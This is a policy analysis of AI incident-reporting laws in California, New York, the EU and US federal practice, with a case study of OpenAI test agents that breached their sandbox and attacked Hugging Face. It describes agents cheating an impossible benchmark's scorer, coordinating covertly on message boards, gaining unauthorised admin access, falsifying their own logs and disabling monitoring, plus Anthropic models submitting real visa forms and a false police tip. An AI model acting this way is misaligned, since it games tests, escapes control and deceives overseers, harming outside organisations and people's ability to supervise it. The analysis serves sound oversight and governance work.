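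Preserving victims' right to compensation is fair, but it makes reporting more expensive. Suppose a victim's claim adds $2 million to the company's $3 million in other costs. Even with full immunity from the regulator, reporting would cost $5 million, while silence would cost an average of $3 million. The company would report only if the penalty for silence exceeded $20 million or the chance of detection rose above a third. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has suggested outside security audits that would let the government check companies' claims. Audits that uncovered hidden incidents would raise the chance of detection without reducing victims' compensation.

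## Who receives AI incident reports and who can punish

A company whose AI system has caused harm may have to report it to a state emergency office, a financial regulator or the European Commission, depending on where the company operates and how severe the harm was. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU has its own reporting duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The US federal government has published voluntary practices and began designing a reporting process in October 2026. None of these regimes creates an independent body, like the US National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate what happened.

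| | California | New York | EU (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | October 2026, voluntary |
| Threshold | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | An agent's significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls; near misses |
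| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | None that binds |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Ordinary federal rules on business secrets |
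| Enforcer and maximum penalty | Attorney general: $1 million per violation | Attorney general: $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | European Commission: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Must anyone investigate? | No, but the office must review the report | No, but the office must review the report | The company, if it has signed the code | The practices ask the company to |

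### California's high threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It calls these companies frontier developers, and "large" ones if they and their affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

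- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes to pass and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

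A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

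These definitions leave out some alarming events. If someone stole the weights of even the most capable model, the company would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. In the invented ambulance case, the patient's death would probably make the incident reportable, because the company had lost control of the agent. If the night clerk had noticed the empty schedule in time, the break-in alone would not have been reportable. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that state officials judged the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face to be below the reporting threshold.

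Only the deception clause covers behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, and it applies only when a model deceives its own developer. It would not cover an agent that simply uses a network route someone left open, because doing so deceives nobody.

The company has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must instead tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, the 24-hour rule applies only to a critical safety incident, and most of that term's definition requires somebody to have been harmed already. A company that found the wiped ambulance schedule while the patient was still waiting might therefore have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone, though other laws might require a warning.

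### What California does with a report

The report can be very short. The state's form has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. It doesn't have to cover the cause. A company that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand logs, question engineers or run the model again. The office can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that sent it.

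The press and the public can't get the reports through a public records request. But this doesn't keep the reports from an enforcer, and it probably wouldn't stop a victim's lawyer from asking a court to order disclosure. The protection is much weaker than what British air accident investigators can offer a pilot.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against a large developer. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the law if they don't. A large developer can be penalized for failing to report, making false statements, failing to publish or submit required documents, or violating its own published safety framework. SB 53 sets no penalty for the harm itself, which is left to other laws.

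The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. In the earlier example, an incident that became known cost a company $3 million in lost business and legal bills. If that company faced a $1 million penalty for not reporting and none for reporting, it would save money by reporting only if the chance of discovery were above 75%. Reporting can also reveal that the company broke its framework, for instance by leaving open a test network it had promised to isolate. If a known breach brought another $1 million penalty, whether or not the company had reported the incident, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 80%.

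An executive may report an incident simply because the law requires it, but the penalty adds little pressure, so a lot depends on whether a company that stays silent expects someone to find out. SB 53 makes discovery more likely by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go directly to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

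### New York's faster deadline and new office

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one much closer to SB 53. The new text uses SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so it has the same gaps.

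Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which leaves a company more room to argue that it had not yet discovered it. Suppose the AI company learns on a Monday that its agent reached the hospital and that a patient died while the schedule was missing. In New York the report would probably be due on Thursday, even if engineers were still working out whether the agent had deleted the schedule.

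Three days is rarely enough to establish a cause. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that deadlines based on the assumption that a company has already analysed the root cause will produce unreliable reports or put unrealistic demands on staff. New York avoids most of this problem by asking for the same brief facts as California and allowing amendments, but the state then learns very little from the first report about why the incident happened.

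Reports go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Large developers will share its costs, and they may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts.

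DIGIT is closer to enforcement than California's emergency office. After a hearing, it can itself fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. It must also consider sending incident reports to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A company's lawyers would be wise to write every report assuming that the unit will read it.

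The $3 million penalty for a repeat violation makes failing to report a greater financial risk than in California. The company with $3 million in other costs would expect to save money by reporting if it put the chance of discovery above 50%, again assuming no penalty for what the report revealed.

DIGIT's authority to write rules may be its most useful power for learning from incidents. S. 8828 expressly allows it to consider requiring further information after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could use this to make companies explain what caused an incident and what they changed, without waiting for the legislature. It would still rely on the company's own account, since the act gives it no power to question witnesses or examine a model.

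New York is also getting a technical centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre could give the state some of the expertise needed to investigate incidents, though its announced work doesn't include such investigations.

Audits may improve detection. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of safety compliance. New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would check whether the company had followed its framework and whether its statements to officials matched the evidence. DIGIT and the attorney general could inspect the full report, and the public would get a summary. A verifier checking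 that evidence might find an incident the company had not disclosed. But companies would choose and pay their verifiers, and state accreditation would be compulsory only from 2029, so verifiers would have some reason to avoid looking closely.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

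A serious incident has to lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes, which Hennis (2026) sets out in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

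This definition is broader than the American one because serious property damage counts even below $1 billion, but it still requires harm. On 5 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that a group of its agents had been using public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. OpenAI officials had reportedly known for weeks. Hennis, a consultant, compared the episode with each of the four outcomes and concluded that the company had no duty to report it. That is his own reading and no regulator has ruled on it, but it is hard to see how posts on a dormant wiki amount to serious harm to property. Investigators would still want to know why the agents had started leaving each other messages in public.

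The code of practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for companies that sign it, as OpenAI has. A company must make its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other outcomes. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

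The code also goes further than the American state laws in addressing the causes of incidents. Signatories commit to investigate their own incidents and give the AI Office a root-cause analysis, including any failure of their safeguards. In the ambulance case, the AI Office would eventually receive the company's explanation of the open route, but not necessarily anyone else's. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

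A separate set of rules covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider has at most 15 days to report, or ten if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses the system must tell the provider first and then the authority.

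These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July the Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, to 2 December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. Until December 2027, an employer who finds that a recruitment system has been illegally rejecting disabled applicants has no duty under the AI Act to report it, although discrimination law still applies.

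### From a scientist's warning to a fine

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission chooses its members, who must be independent of AI companies. The panel can start a process that may end in a fine, but it can't impose one:

1. The panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.
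2. The AI Office informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then use its powers to look into the matter. It doesn't have to.
3. The Commission can demand documents and other information from the company. If the panel needs information for its own work, it has to ask the Commission to request it.
4. The AI Office can evaluate the model, either because the documents were not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work.
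5. The Commission can tell the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
6. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, withholds information or access, or ignores a required measure. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can take any of the later steps without an alert. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties began.

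In the terms used for other sectors, a qualified alert is a referral, since the panel's experts can't punish anyone themselves and are alerting an authority that can. But the panel is a weak review body because the Act gives it no automatic right to see incident reports, which go to the AI Office. Its members may first learn of an incident from the news.

The AI Office has the access an AI accident investigator would want, including the chance to test the model, but it is part of the European Commission, which sets the fines. The Office can appoint members of the scientific panel to carry out an evaluation, so the experts who warned the Office about a model could later gather evidence for a penalty. The AI Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information from outsiders, but it has no equivalent of the British "safe space" that would keep an engineer's account from the officials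 preparing a fine.

Wei and Heim's warning about mixing learning with accountability applies here, though the size of the fines for not reporting partly offsets the problem. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for staying silent. If reporting would cost it €3 million and lead to no fine, reporting would save it money on average whenever the chance of discovery was above 1%. If it also expected its report to lead to a €30 million fine for the underlying failure, the chance would have to be above 11%. These figures are based on the maximum fine for silence, which the Commission may seldom impose. Even so, the EU can put far more financial pressure on a company to report than California or New York can.

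The pressure may be less effective at making companies candid. A company can meet its deadline with an account that admits as little as possible, and officials may not know which questions to ask. The AI Office's power to evaluate the model would help, if the office is willing to use it on a company that has reported on time.

### The White House process and the federal practices

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications. The company had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its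 systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

The White House's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later, according to Hoefer, it asked Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Michael's department buys advanced AI, so it may be reluctant to publicise faults in the systems it uses.

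The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies that do not prosecute companies published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train and evaluate AI agents. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards.

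The agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the measures its operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications seem to fit, because the model left its practice environment for a live government website. The ambulance case also seems to fit, whether or not the clerk noticed the schedule in time.

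A "control near miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The practices provide channels for sharing both control incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Under the practices, an event is not a control incident if its main cause was an outsider directing the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. The distinction helps investigators because a company would fix the two problems differently, but it could be hard to apply in the first few days, before anyone knows where an agent's instructions came from.

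The agencies also ask for far more than the few sentences that California requires. They ask a company to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what its agents did and look for the root cause, then write an after-action report and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. A good accident investigator would take many of these steps, but here the company takes them itself and is free not to.

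State law could give federal guidance more force. California and New York let their offices accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least roughly as strict and aimed at catastrophic risk. A company that chose this route would break state law if it failed to meet the federal standard, even if the standard was voluntary for everyone else. The October practices may not qualify, since they were written for a different purpose. New York would still require the company to send DIGIT a copy of any report the federal standard required. California has no such condition, so its emergency office could stop learning of incidents in the state.

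The states also complicate the task force's plan, reported in November, for agencies to limit liability so that companies would come forward. A federal agency's promise not to penalise a company would not by itself bind the attorneys general of California or New York. Hoefer notes that a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, information that would interest a prosecutor or a plaintiff as much as a safety researcher. A company might tell a federal agency everything under a promise of leniency and then face a state lawsuit over the same facts. Only Congress could clearly settle this, by overriding state law, but the main bills before it in late 2026 would not override stronger state laws.

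These deadlines don't help if a company doesn't notice the incident. In July 2026, another Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. A 72-hour deadline that starts when the company learns of an event would have shortened only the time between detection and notification. The practices' advice on logs addresses the longer delay before detection, but no enforcer can make companies follow it.

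### Should companies have to report near misses?

The Frontier Model Forum argued in May 2026 that mandatory reporting should stay narrow. It worried that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones, and that companies would interpret vague terms differently. It preferred that companies share information about near misses voluntarily, and warned that they would share less if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report.

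The forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but the claim is hard to assess because its brief does not describe any of the improvements. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, and at the time of the brief the forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. An official trying to find out whether several companies had the same weakness in their test networks could not rely on the forum for that information.

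GovAI instead recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the recent break-ins from independent researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the AI companies' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws by then, which suggests that those laws were missing the events that most needed to be reported.

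The concern about volume is a good reason to define near misses carefully, because companies run agents on enormous numbers of tasks and a loose definition could cover every blocked command. The federal agencies' wording already leaves out insignificant actions, and a law could narrow it further, for example to cases where an agent reached a computer outside the company. The break-ins of 2026 would have met that test without anyone having to show injury or $1 billion in damage.

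OpenAI, a member of the forum, has moved some way towards this position. In August 2026 it asked California to require companies to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would make companies more likely to notice an incident, but would not by itself oblige them to tell anyone.

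Officials would also need a way to sort a larger number of reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists this among the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53, and says the state must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. If the first total is close to zero, after a year in which several companies' models broke into other organisations' computers, legislators will have good reason to lower the threshold.

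## The OpenAI and Hugging Face hack: outside review and state lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done, and in November California sued the company. The researchers had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, which are the main subject of the lawsuit, so their report can settle little of the dispute.

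### The attack and the earlier signs

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was working under contract to METR.

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks that test whether an AI can break into practice software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. The attack began on 11 July and, by the state's account, lasted roughly two and a half days.

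The hack grew out of an attempt to cheat on the test. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment. They were also trying to get past a check on their methods that OpenAI had apparently never put in place.

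About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, though for the test OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. There had been earlier signs of trouble. Wijk and colleagues describe how, on 26 June, agents found a way to get administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI later told a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

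OpenAI announced the hack on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It later published its own technical report, which drew partly on the outside inquiry. The company has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and much more spending on stopping bad behaviour quickly.

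### What OpenAI let the researchers examine

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of the inquiry on 29 July, eight days after the announcement. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data, which brought the total to six days. They published their report on 26 August.

The inquiry differed in almost every respect from the US transport safety board's investigation of the Uber crash in Tempe.

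| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Transport board on the Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided to investigate | OpenAI, by inviting the researchers | The Board |
| Length | Six days on site, over less than three weeks | 20 months |
| Subject | What the agents did, how they reasoned and how they cooperated | The cause of the crash, including Uber's supervision and Arizona's oversight |
| Access | What OpenAI agreed to supply | Subpoena power, plus data from the companies |
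| Final say over the published text | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The Board |
| Recommendations | Outside the agreed scope | Six |

OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the part of a break-in by agents to OpenAI's own infrastructure that happened after 13 July.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. The first six closely resembled questions that METR had published as a model for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a reasonable question, and anyone running a similar test can use the answer, which was that impossible tasks encouraged the agents to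 look for ways to cheat. But it draws attention to the design of the test and away from the people supervising it.

The agreement left out three questions from METR's earlier list: whether the hack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the extent of the security damage, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of the company's investigation and repairs.

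In the invented ambulance case, an inquiry on these terms could explain in detail how the agent came to wipe the schedule, but it could not ask why two employees had known about the open route and done nothing. The transport board asked that kind of question after the Tempe crash, which led it from the distracted operator to Uber's decision to put only one person in each car.

Within these limits, the researchers received records of the agents' actions, including their unedited reasoning, and talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI supplied more data at their request several times.

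The return visits gave the researchers better evidence. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's run, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that had used the message board for something else. After the researchers complained about gaps, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that used the board and gave them the resulting 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first set. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the researchers would have had less than a quarter of the transcripts.

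### Weak points in the evidence

The final collection contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Three people could not read all of it in six days, so they used AI agents to search and summarise it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time. The agents often accepted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which may have made the attackers' reasoning look better than it was. The researchers saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand, but the agents' analysis alone ran to well over a thousand pages.

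At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, also contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the examples the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. Unlike air accident investigators, a review body for AI would routinely have to check whether the system under investigation had altered its own records, and would want a copy of the logs that the agents could not reach.

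Other records were incomplete. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' message board activity during the week of the attack.

The researchers also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, nobody could repeat the test with one condition changed, such as removing the impossible tasks to see whether the agents still looked for each other. The agents' written reasoning was therefore the main evidence of why they acted as they did.

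The report is therefore more reliable on what the agents did than on why they did it. Its account of the sequence of events also has gaps. Many of the agents, including the ones that had been coordinating the attack, stopped early on 12 July, and the researchers did not know why. An accident investigator would want to know whether something at OpenAI had limited the attack or the agents had run out of time.

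### Redactions and the wish to be invited back

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version the researchers gave the company had more than 100. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

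The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, apart from the removals noted in the text. This is useful because readers who can't see the missing information still know roughly where it would have been and whether the researchers thought it important.

OpenAI also commented on drafts, and in response the researchers made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, they admit that their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction was also affected by a concern that their work might discourage AI developers from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents in future. They add that they stand by their conclusions.

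METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. These credits are a less serious conflict of interest than METR's need for future access, because the researchers spent them on analysing OpenAI's data and METR had none left to keep. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, as the same footnote acknowledges, and a company that disliked this report could decline to invite METR next time.

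A fair objection is that readers can't tell which decisions the concern affected. It may have only softened some wording, which would matter little, but if it led the researchers to leave out something embarrassing that was relevant but not essential, the public would never know. The researchers' assurance helps only if readers trust them, and people usually trust an investigator because the company under investigation can't affect the investigator's future.

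In METR's defence, it told readers about the problem, which few organisations in its position would have done. Wijk and colleagues argue that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable, and call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI let the researchers in while its own investigation was still under way and staff were unusually busy. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and provided better data when they found fault with its data.

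The inquiry sets a good precedent for openness but a poor one for independence. Another company could cite it to justify choosing its own dates, approving the questions and editing the result. The transport board also depended on Uber for technical help, but Uber could not have stopped the board from investigating the company's next crash.

The footnote resembles the argument for the British "safe space", applied to a company instead of a pilot. British law keeps a pilot's interview from prosecutors, but METR could not promise OpenAI the same protection for its evidence. It could offer OpenAI a say over the published text, so the public lost information that a prosecutor might still obtain by demanding the originals. Legal protection for evidence would let the reviewers publish a fuller account of the causes while keeping the interviews out of court.

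### The states and the Federal Trade Commission

Fifteen state attorneys general, including those of Alabama, Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas, wrote to OpenAI about the hack. They thought the company might have broken state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told OpenAI to preserve all relevant documents and data, to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. The announcement wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" the model in July; most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI was only testing.

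The demand to preserve evidence made sense because agents had been trying to alter their own records and most of the transcripts METR saw were already missing small parts. Such a demand does not oblige a company to hand anything over.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law nationally, opened an investigation of the whole industry after the hack. Such investigations can take years (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

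California moved faster. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to working with his office and would provide information about the hack and its response. Bonta sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after the subpoena.

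The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents in general terms. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, according to Myrow.

If the state's description is even roughly right, three researchers with no legal powers got far more information from OpenAI in six days than the attorney general of its home state got in nearly seven weeks. The researchers could not fine the company and had agreed to let it edit their report. Neither was true of the attorney general, and any lawyer advising OpenAI would have expected its answers to be used in a complaint. The contrast clearly illustrates the main argument for separating review from enforcement.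 It also shows that a subpoena achieves little in the short run against a company willing to resist, because the state has to go to court to enforce it.

### The state's case

In Tempe, prosecutors dealt with one operator's inattention, and a review body explained the company decisions behind it. The roles are nearly reversed in the Hugging Face case, where the outside reviewers studied the agents' conduct and the enforcer is asking about management.

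Bonta's complaint argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It rejects the idea of AI systems "run amok" and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI has instead described the hack as evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and do dangerous things nobody told them to do.

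These accounts are compatible. METR's report supports OpenAI's description, since no human directed the attack and the agents' instructions told them to do something else. But it also partly supports the state's case. Agents had gained administrator access inside OpenAI on 26 June, more than two weeks before the attack, and were already leaving each other messages. The researchers did not examine whether anyone at OpenAI saw this at the time or what they did about it, and a court will probably have to decide that.

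The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models in secure, constantly monitored environments. It also alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint adds that OpenAI had not set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for.

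The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Judges have applied it more often to things like pollution than to software. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim looks harder to prove because much of the harm it describes, such as attacks on hospitals and power grids, has not happened.

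Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. KPBS reported that the complaint draws on the company's disclosures, including incidents it had begun to publish voluntarily. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites an October report from OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a report a month later that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint also puts the number of agents at about 1,200 on the message board and 700 in the attack. These figures match those published by Wijk and colleagues, although the state may have taken them from OpenAI's technical report.

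Other AI companies will notice that if OpenAI had published less, the state would have had less to quote. But OpenAI published most of this material after the hack was public, when silence would have hurt it more, and the state's main grievance is what OpenAI has still not disclosed. The lawsuit is likely to discourage disclosure most when nobody outside a company knows about an incident.

### More than 80 losses of control

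During the state's investigation, OpenAI disclosed more than 80 occasions on which agents it was testing had escaped its control, the complaint says. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and IBTimes UK notes that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, since an agent can escape its operator's control without attacking anyone. OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. In reply, the state points to a June incident in which one of the company's agents got into an Australian government health statistics portal.

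The other 80 or so cases would probably be more useful to an accident investigator than the attack itself. They might show which controls fail most often, how soon OpenAI usually notices, and whether its repairs work. METR's agreement excluded the question of a wider pattern, and the state says OpenAI has refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents the company knows of. So only OpenAI can study the whole set, and outsiders cannot check its claim that the rest were less serious.

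### What California wants from the court

The state asks for court orders to stop the practices it complains of and remove the alleged nuisance. It wants OpenAI to give back any money gained through unfair competition and surrender profits from the misconduct. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

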